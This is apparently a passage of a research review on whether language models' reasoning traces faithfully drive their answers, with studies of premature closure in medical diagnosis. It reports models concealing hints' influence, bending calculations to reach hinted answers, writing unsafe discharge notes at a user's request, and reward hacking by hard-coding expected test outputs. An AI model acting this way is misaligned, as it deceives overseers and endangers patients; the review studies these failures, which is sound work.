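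They then chose eight tasks with scores close to zero, such as rotating a grid of numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. With reinforcement learning alone, the average score ended at about 0.05. When they fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, the average ended at about 0.4. Accuracy also improved, so the student had not merely become dependent on the text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly reports that a small Llama model reasoned more faithfully after fine-tuning on explicit traces than after fine-tuning on final answers.

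*Correlation or Causation* (2025), however, reports that supervised fine-tuning generally weakened the causal link between trace and answer, and that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did not differ significantly in this respect from an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, the same distilled model needed its trace for common sense and logic puzzles but not for reading comprehension, so a different mix of tasks could make it look much more or much less dependent on its trace.

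The studies also measured different things, and a single trace could produce all of their results. Suppose a distilled student reads the case of the man with tearing chest pain and at first leans towards a heart attack. It writes that a normal heart tracing rules out a heart attack, then concludes that he has a dissection. Jiang and colleagues' judge should mark that step as false, because some heart attacks do not show on the first tracing. Forced answering would show that the step changed the answer. If the words "query dissection" on the referral letter had prompted the student to write that step, and the trace never mentioned the letter, a test with hints would show that the trace was unfaithful.

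## Do language models close clinical cases too early?

Researchers use "premature closure" and "anchoring" for at least three different faults in language models. Suppose the man with tearing chest pain has so far said only that his chest hurts. A model may answer too soon, diagnosing a heart attack without asking for more information. It may fail to revise, keeping that diagnosis after being told that the blood pressure is much lower in his left arm. Or it may rationalise, settling on a heart attack internally and then writing alternatives and reasons for excluding them to fit that diagnosis. Researchers can detect the first two faults from a model's answers alone, but to show the third they also need evidence of how the model reached its answer.

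### Answering without enough evidence

Handler and colleagues define premature closure in models as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which mostly means answering too soon. They gave five models 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a similar set from African medical schools, after removing the correct option from half the questions in each set. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

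The team also tested the models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, and on 191 adversarial queries that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. On average, the models gave inappropriate answers to 30% of the HealthBench questions and 78% of the adversarial queries.

Handler and colleagues then added a safety instruction. For multiple-choice questions, it told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident in an option. For the others, it told them to admit when they lacked information and to send urgent cases for immediate care. The rates of premature closure, in per cent, without and with the instruction were:

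| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, altered | 81, 65 | 78, 53 | 55, 48 | 64, 42 | 75, 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, altered | 82, 66 | 74, 48 | 53, 45 | 68, 47 | 73, 34 |
| HealthBench | 25, 19 | 45, 38 | 34, 28 | 21, 16 | 24, 16 |
| Adversarial | 59, 51 | 91, 82 | 77, 62 | 74, 54 | 90, 76 |

The instruction lowered every model's rate on every test. The average fell from about 70% to 48% on the altered multiple-choice questions, and the rates fell by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial queries. Grok 3 improved a lot but became less accurate on the unaltered questions, where the other four models lost only about one point.

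Some of these errors differ from a doctor's premature closure. The altered multiple-choice questions still described the whole case, so the models had enough evidence but failed to reject the options. In one adversarial query, a child had clear signs of appendicitis and the user asked for notes to discharge him. Some models named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway, which looks more like obedience to the user.

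The closest match is a group of 181 HealthBench questions that left out necessary context but showed no sign of danger. The models answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for more, compared with 5% to 36% of similar questions that hinted at an emergency. This measure still differs from the clinical idea, in which a doctor closes a case too early by considering too few diagnoses. When a patient described trembling hands, Grok 3 listed many possible causes, and this counted as premature closure because it did not ask for details first.

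Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, controlled the timing more closely. They split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed 11 models one piece per turn. In one version, the models saw the question and answer options at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information. They could change their answers later. In the other version, the models saw the question only at the end.

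With the question at the start, over 55% of first answers came within two turns. Med42 70B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before it knew anything about the patient. GPT-5 mini did this in 5.9% of cases. On the MedQA cases, accuracy for four of the models, in per cent, was:

| Model | First answer | Final answer, after any changes | Question shown only at the end | Whole case at once |
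| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Med42 8B | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Med42 70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |

The scores in the first column are low because the models answered too soon. By the second and third columns, the models had seen the same evidence, so the difference between those scores shows how far they failed to revise their early answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 20B corrected themselves, so answering early didn't lower their final scores. The two Med42 models ended 11 to 14 points lower than when they had no chance to answer early.

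Fang and colleagues argue that premature commitment prevents models from correcting themselves. That fits the Med42 models but not GPT-5 mini, which changed a wrong first answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7%. Some models committed too late instead. MedGemma 27B, also trained for medicine, usually answered late in a case and gave no answer in 47% of nine-turn cases.

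### Moving the same finding within a case

Medical students made about as many errors that matched a distracting finding when Al Essa and colleagues put it at the end of a case as when they put it at the start. Several teams have now changed the order of findings in cases given to language models.

Fang and colleagues placed the same laboratory results, which they call "lures", at turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases. GPT-5 mini gave its first answer immediately after seeing them in 75.0%, 13.9% and 8.3% of cases respectively. This comparison exaggerates the effect of position. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5 mini first answered before turn 4 on average, so it had often answered before results placed at turn 5 or 10 appeared. The percentages also appear to be based on only 36 cases. Some of the early answers were also reasonable. The effect was strongest for illnesses that doctors diagnose largely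 from laboratory tests, where answering early did less harm.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied emergency triage, in which a nurse rates how urgently a patient needs care on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave six models increasingly long portions of 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations, starting with the four utterances that contain the patient's main complaint. They scored agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and penalized large errors more than small ones.

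The models scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after the opening of the conversation, and between 0.33 and 0.46 after all of it. Given the patient's full structured record instead, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint and fail to use what follows.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Moving the complaint to the end left scores after the whole conversation about the same as in the original order. Shuffling the conversation also made little difference to the final scores, and even deleting the complaint lowered them by less than 0.1. Equal scores can come from different mistakes, but a strong tendency to anchor on whatever came first should have shown up here. The models also couldn't anchor on their earlier answers, because each portion arrived in a fresh prompt that didn't include them.

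They did use the later evidence badly. In the four open models, the probability of the correct rating typically fell by a factor of two to six from the start of the conversation to the end.

In another test, the models could choose to wait. Most committed within the first half of the conversation after the opening, while three clinicians with emergency experience tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.30. Waiting longer would probably not have helped the models much, since more evidence did not improve their answers when they were forced to give one.

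Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, found a clearer effect of order. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who each had two diseases. It interviewed every patient twice, starting once with findings from one disease and once with findings from the other. The model tended to settle on the disease that the opening findings suggested and keep asking about it. It found the other disease mainly when evidence it had already seen pointed to it.

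This may come more from the questions the model asked than from a failure to revise its diagnosis. In a related experiment, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree did but gained less information from them. If a model never asks about the second disease, it has no contrary evidence to take into account. Kesmen and colleagues also found that making models ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

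*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that search for documents. The first page of results included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Swapping their order shifted the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten tested, although the two conditions were not matched for difficulty.

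Order seems to matter most when it affects what a model looks for next. A model filling in a chest X-ray template has the whole image from the start, so order may matter much less.

### Keeping a first diagnosis

Braitsch and colleagues tested models on blood-cancer cases, and the models requested data and gave a diagnosis in each of three rounds. Of the 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 34.4% were fully right by the last round. The researchers attribute the uncorrected diagnoses to anchoring. They say wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but their figures are 65.6% for wrong diagnoses and 49.2% for right ones, a ratio of about 1.3.

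The standard also rose from round to round. "Acute leukemia" could earn full marks at first, while the last round might require the genetic subtype and the fact that the disease had returned. Some diagnoses counted as uncorrected may therefore have improved. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

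The published traces give more direct examples. When a woman had a fever and a cough after a stem-cell transplant, Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis for all three rounds, missing the return of her bone-marrow disease. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly inferred that a man had HIV from two drugs on his medication list, and spent the first round attributing a lump on his ankle to Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. He was taking the drugs as a precaution after a transplant, and his lymphoma had returned.

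In a third case, Qwen3 Next 80B proposed a lymphoma-like complication of transplantation and kept that diagnosis in the second round, when biopsy results were available. The patient actually had a rare blood cancer. The benchmark had marked the model's earlier diagnosis as partly correct, and the trace cites this as a reason to keep it, so the error may not have been simply a failure to revise.

Other examples show a different fault or none. Kimi K2 Thinking answered too soon when it diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests, and it missed an acute leukaemia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its diagnosis from one lymphoma to another when genetic results pointed to the second. Models saw only the results they requested, so some that appeared not to revise a diagnosis may not have requested the tests that would have given them reason to.

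Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested revision without any need to gather evidence, though not on clinical cases. They cut off one model's trace at a point where it would have answered wrongly and had another, usually stronger, model continue it. On GPQA-Diamond science questions, the second model repeated the first one's wrong answer at these rates, depending on the pair of models:

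| Share of the trace supplied | Second model continues freely | Second model must answer at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15% to 33% | 28% to 51% |
| 80% | 30% to 57% | 50% to 66% |

Models therefore have trouble recovering from a wrong start, especially a long one, but further reasoning helps. When the second model was given 20% of the trace and could continue reasoning, it reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases. It might have given some of the repeated answers anyway. The questions that the first model was still getting wrong near the end of its trace were also probably harder, which could explain part of the rise between the two rows.

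### Reasons that follow a decision

These experiments measure answers, so they can't show that a model wrote its reasons to fit a decision it had already made. Detecting an answer early in a model's activations comes closer to showing this, but the clinical studies mostly examine text.

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) looked at traces that ended without a usable answer. They adapted Gemma 4 31B to diagnose problems in mothers and children and let it write up to 3,000 tokens for each of 434 cases. In 94 cases, it produced no answer that the scoring program could accept. Text-matching rules found a diagnosis already stated in 75 of these traces, and when the model continued, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. For an earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, the rules found a diagnosis in 75 of 93 such traces, and the continuation matched it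 in 58.

In the later version, 35 of the 75 unfinished traces also contained at least two declarations of the same diagnosis near the end, compared with 15 of 340 traces that produced an answer. In these cases at least, much of the late text seems to have added little.

But the rules picked the last diagnosis in the trace, often after thousands of tokens, so the match does not show that the model decided early. The model then had at most 512 tokens to continue and was asked for its answer in a set format, which left little room to reconsider. Even so, it sometimes changed its answer, in one case from juvenile arthritis to bone cancer. A model that had inferred its diagnosis from the evidence would also be likely to repeat it when asked to finish. Adewuyi and colleagues describe their method as reading what is already in a trace, and distinguish it from interventions that force an early answer.

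Reading traces for signs of bias is no more conclusive. In Braitsch and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 1,008 traces from 17 models. It judged that 91.1% met a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning and flagged errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 8.8%. Yet across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses in any round were fully correct. A convincing trace can end in a wrong diagnosis because the model reasoned well from too little data or because it argued for an answer it had already chosen, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

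### Are templates the cause?

Most of these studies did not compare fixed steps with free reasoning, so they can't show that templates cause any of the three faults, and other causes are plausible. Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. That could encourage models to answer too soon whatever form their traces take.

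Srirag and colleagues did make the comparison, by changing the prompt. They tested their six models with no reasoning, with free reasoning, and with four fixed steps: understand the complaint, extract the clinical details, find the branch of the triage rules that applies, and apply it. Agreement with the correct rating after the whole conversation was:

| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Fixed steps |
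| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.263 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.332 | 0.309 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.339 | 0.244 | 0.323 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.457 | 0.393 | 0.399 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.347 | 0.316 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.391 | 0.321 | 0.268 |

Four models did worse with fixed steps than with free reasoning and two did better, but the margins of error overlap for all six. With fixed steps, every model scored lower after the whole conversation than after only the opening. The same was true of four models with free reasoning and five with no reasoning, so the failure to benefit from later evidence does not depend on a template.

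The experiment doesn't show whether training on templated traces would make early closure worse, because the models only received the steps in a prompt. The contrast between fixed and free reasoning was also weaker than it looks. Every prompt gave the triage rules as a sequence of four questions and told the model to follow them exactly, so the free traces may have followed a fixed order too.

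## Which tests show whether a trace drives the answer?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the trace above it by changing the prompt or the trace and checking whether the answer changes too. Two studies from 2023 established this approach. Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their traces never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, planted mistakes in them and reworded them.

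A researcher using these tests can mistake a trace that drove the answer for a rationalisation (a false positive) or fail to detect a rationalisation (a false negative).

### Removing the trace

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use one of the simplest tests. They replace the whole trace with three dots, ask the model for the answer again, and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes.

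Removing the trace gives false positives for unfaithfulness when the model can also answer without it. If tearing pain and unequal blood pressures are enough for a model to say "dissection" at once, it will give the same answer without a trace that lists those findings. Lanham and colleagues accepted that a post-hoc trace may still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, but that unfaithful traces were more common when those beliefs were weak.

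A changed answer can also be misleading. If a distilled model no longer tends to answer directly, its answers will change under this test whether or not the content of its traces mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also use a test that alters the model rather than the text. They retrain the model to forget one step of its trace, then ask for an answer without a trace. If the answer changes, the decision relied on what that step describes. A trace written after the decision can pass this test if it names what the decision was based on.

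### Putting words in the trace

If a model ignored its trace, text inserted there would have no effect. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tried this with 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers inserted a line telling the model to leave him out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him. The table gives averages over all 50 requests:

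| Model | Item included, nothing inserted | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted line usually changed the list, and the models usually gave some other reason for the change, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only about responses that had dropped the item, and in another that they asked it about all 30,000. If they asked about all of them, the rates include many DeepSeek-R1 lists that still contained the item, so the model had no omission to admit.

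The experiment shows that models can act on what is in their traces, but not that their own sentences normally have this effect. The inserted line "I must avoid Einstein" is an order, unlike a line such as "normal oxygen level". In Cox and colleagues' study, models changed answers they had settled on early when a mistake was planted in the trace. A model that has already chosen its answer may likewise follow an inserted line, so insertion tests can fail to detect that the answer was chosen in advance.

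Inserting text into the trace can produce false positives if the model treats the text as foreign and disregards it. This doesn't seem to have happened much here. When Hao and colleagues put a line about Lincoln in the trace, the model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", whereas when they put a similar line in the user's message, it wrote that the user wanted to exclude him.

### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

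Medical image models tend to rely on the text they receive more than on the image. If a researcher edits a model's reasoning and returns it, the answer may change only because the model follows whatever text it is given, not because its reasoning drives the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities for LLaVA-Med and for MedGemma, the model that Berger and colleagues trained on chest X-rays.

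Each model first answered questions about scans and gave its reasoning. Another model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the size of a mass or whether it was there at all, and worked out what answer the edited version implied. Bhowal and colleagues presented the edited text either as evidence in the prompt, with an instruction to trust it, or as the model's own trace, from which it had only to write the answer. The answer changed to the implied one this often:

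| Where the edited text appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the prompt, as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In the trace, as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content.

Someone who tested LLaVA-Med only through the prompt would have concluded that it mostly ignores its reasoning. Without the instruction to trust the text, it changed only 18.4% of its answers when the text was labeled "Your own earlier finding", compared with about 26% when it was labeled as a senior radiologist's or a medical student's note and 38.0% when it was labeled "Evidence". For MedGemma, the label made little difference, but removing the instruction lowered the share of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of its changes came from obeying the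 instruction.

The figures for the models' own traces probably overstate how much the traces drive the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, as in "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". For a yes-or-no question about heart size, that sentence nearly states the answer. A model that follows an edited version of it is avoiding a contradiction, which requires less reasoning than inferring a diagnosis from findings.

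The averages also combine types of edit that the models followed at very different rates. LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether something was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. For edits that swapped left and right, the rates were only 17.2% and 47.4%, though these figures come from 29 and 38 questions.

### Deleting findings from the case

Other medical studies test a step by removing the evidence it cites. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to reason in at most five steps and quote a phrase from the question in each. The sample prompts show that the researchers then blanked out the quoted phrase in the question and had the model start again, although they describe the test as removing one step at a time. Blanking out the phrase changed the answer for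 only 10% to 12% of steps.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled by a removal | Wrong answers corrected by a removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% |

Across all 100 questions, removals made a right answer wrong about two to five times as often as they corrected a wrong one, so accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed, which they see as a likely sign of rationalisation, but the last column covers only the 8 to 14 questions each model had got wrong.

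Redundant evidence could also explain the low share of changed answers. In one case, a six-month-old boy had repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large microbe-filled spaces in his white blood cells. The first step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections". With that phrase blanked out, the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood cells still pointed to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, so a careful doctor would have given the same answer. Removing one finding at a time therefore produces false positives whenever the evidence is redundant, which is why Afolabi and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

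This method has false negatives too, because it tests whether the finding affects the answer, not whether the written step does. Suppose a model settles on dissection as soon as it reads about the unequal blood pressures, then cites them in its trace. Deleting the pressures from the notes would change the diagnosis, even though the line in the trace had no effect. A blank in the notes might also change the answer by itself.

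Bolla and colleagues ran into similar problems when they deleted the clinical concepts that six models had cited. Overall, 23.3% of deletions changed the answer, with 21.2% doing so on questions the model got right and 39.8% on those it got wrong. They suggest that right answers often come from shortcuts that the model justifies afterwards. But an easy case may contain several findings that each point to the right diagnosis, so no single one is necessary.

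Wrong answers may also be less stable. Models that answered repeated questions more consistently tended to have fewer answers changed by deletions (a correlation of −0.47). An answer that varies between repeats of the same question will also vary after a deletion, no matter what is deleted. Comparing each deletion with a repeat in which nothing is deleted would separate the deletion's effect from this variation.

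Sometimes it isn't clear what a deletion removed. In a published example about a newborn with a heart defect, three concepts counted as driving the answer. Two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that the summary of the baby's case doesn't mention.

### Adding a hint

Hint tests, like the one Lewis-Lim and colleagues used on distilled models, add a misleading hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it when the model changes its answer.

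In the best-known results, from Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention.

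The rates also depend on who does the checking. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, then repeated the analysis with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these rates for the same responses:

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
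| Hidden-looking data mark it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword rules accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", while the judge had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A model can mention a professor in passing, so the rates in the second column probably include many false negatives.

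The result also depends on whether the researcher checks the trace or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that a user would see. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

Hints also sway models on medical questions. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the three models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51 of 100 explanations and the other two never did, although the prompt limited explanations to two to four sentences. With Turpin's older method, which made B the right option in every example in the prompt, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of test questions.

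Some traces that appear to conceal a hint are only badly formatted. In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot used hints to compare four training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. The earliest version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, appeared to conceal the hint most often. But in 85% of those cases the trace rambled for thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In the other 15% it was empty or came after the answer. These traces count as unfaithful in the statistics, though the model had not written a misleading argument.

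The model did write misleading arguments after later stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly chose the hinted answer anyway. After further training on preferences between responses, it hid the hint's influence in over half of cases where it followed one. It often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign to make its calculation produce the hinted answer.

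A simple hint is also close to the worst case for testing whether a model relies on its trace, since the model can copy "the answer is B" without any working. Dhoot had earlier found, across 11 models, that hints requiring a calculation forced the models to write out their reasoning. Hint tests detect only influences that the researcher planted, so a model could acknowledge every hint and still rationalise a diagnosis it chose because of a prominent, distracting finding.

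### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues treat these results as evidence that traces often fail as explanations. In their view, a faithful trace must disclose every critical cause of the answer. If a hint changed the answer but the trace gives other reasons, a reader who relies on the trace will be wrong about why the model chose that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that this confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so no short text could report all of it. A trace may leave out the hint and still describe reasoning the model used. They tested this on three small models, where the usual method marked at least 80% of traces as unfaithful in every setting. Many of these traces passed other tests. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings,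 and in up to 60% for one model. In Llama-3.2-3B, making the model forget a step changed at least half of the answers they could test this way, but it changed far fewer in Gemma-3-4B.

They also let the models try again, since a trace that leaves out the hint only because it is a compressed account may include it on another attempt. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B after 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was an answer marked in the data or with black squares, more attempts made little difference.

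This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but a doctor normally reads only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the models were only occasionally faithful, more attempts should produce similar growth in mentions for all kinds of hint. But growth would also be nearly flat for a hint that models almost never mention.

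Their last argument splits the hint's effect into two parts. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(with hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

effect through the trace = p(no hint, trace written with hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives dissection a probability of 0.2 after reading the chest-pain notes and its original trace. Adding "query dissection" to the notes but keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.5, so the phrase has a direct effect of 0.3. Using the original notes with the trace the model wrote when the phrase was present raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, so the phrase's effect through the trace is 0.4.

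When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three models on every test, even though none of these traces mentioned the professor. When the hint was the answer marked in the data, the direct effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava take the first result to mean that the traces were not purely post-hoc. However, a trace written to justify an answer the model had already chosen would also make that answer more probable to any reader, including the model. The first result therefore shows that the trace could carry the hint's influence, but not that the model was still undecided when it wrote the trace.

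Another weakness is that their automatic judge detected only 31% of the traces that people marked as acknowledging the hint, so some traces labeled "unfaithful" did mention it. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to report every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. When a trace doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, that is good evidence that the trace omits an important cause, but poor evidence that the trace had no effect on the answer. The omission still matters to, for example, a doctor who needs to know that the referral letter swayed the diagnosis.

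### Asking the question in reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ask a model, without hints, whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If the model answers yes to both or no to both, the two answers can't both be right.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. In one of those wrong attempts, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents instead of comparing hemispheres. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and chose arguments to support it.

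The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and the errors went in that direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. All of these models are now old.

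False positives are possible because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls. It might genuinely recall one release date for a film when asked whether it came out earlier and another when asked whether it came out later. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias toward one answer before the trace began, but they don't consider the matter settled. When they took many more samples from the models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, about 76% of those pairs still qualified, so the rest were probably due to chance.

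False negatives are a bigger problem. A model that settles on the right answer early and then writes a justification will answer both versions correctly and pass. Recent models' low rates therefore show that they seldom contradict themselves in this way, but they could still rationalise often.

### Through the trace or around it

Each of these tests needs its own hints, edits or pairs of questions. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that works on any task. Information in the question can reach the answer through the trace, or the model can look back at the question and bypass the trace. They set three requirements for a faithful trace, where Q is the question, R the trace and A the answer:

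- sufficiency: someone who sees only the trace can predict the answer, so H(A | R) is low;
- completeness: once the trace is known, the question adds almost nothing, so I(Q; A | R) ≈ 0;
- necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

They estimate sufficiency by having another model predict the answer from the trace. For the other two, they measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each earlier token. If g is that sensitivity, then

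share from the question = total g over question tokens ÷ total g over all tokens

share from the trace = total g over trace tokens ÷ total g over all tokens

If the total sensitivity is 3 for the question's tokens, 6 for the trace's and 1 for the answer's own, the question's share is 0.3 and the trace's is 0.6. A low share for the question suggests that the trace is complete, and a high share for the trace suggests that it is necessary.

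Another test hides the question or the trace from the model while it computes the answer and measures how much its probabilities change. This worked less well when Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answers, with a distilled DeepSeek model that acknowledged 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the sufficiency measure ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected. But hiding the trace affected Qwen less, which would wrongly suggest that it relied on its trace less. The effect of hiding the question also depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer. However, the comparison involved only two models and used acknowledged hints as its standard for faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

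The measure can give false positives. A model may score as bypassing its reasoning when it has good reason to look back, like a doctor who checks the notes once more before signing a diagnosis.

Jia and colleagues then altered the reinforcement learning updates so that models learned less from direct links between question and answer. They did this without rewarding good scores on their measures. In the most successful version, only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the changes in the model's weights.

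They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. With the altered updates, the hinted number appeared in far more of its traces, though that alone could mean that the model had learned to write working that led to the number. Changing the number in the trace also moved the answer about as much as, or more than, changing it in the question. After ordinary training, the question had more influence.

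In the next experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing a visible set of tests. They learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The altered training did not stop the cheating, but with three of its four versions the trace revealed it much more often than with ordinary training, where models almost never disclosed it.

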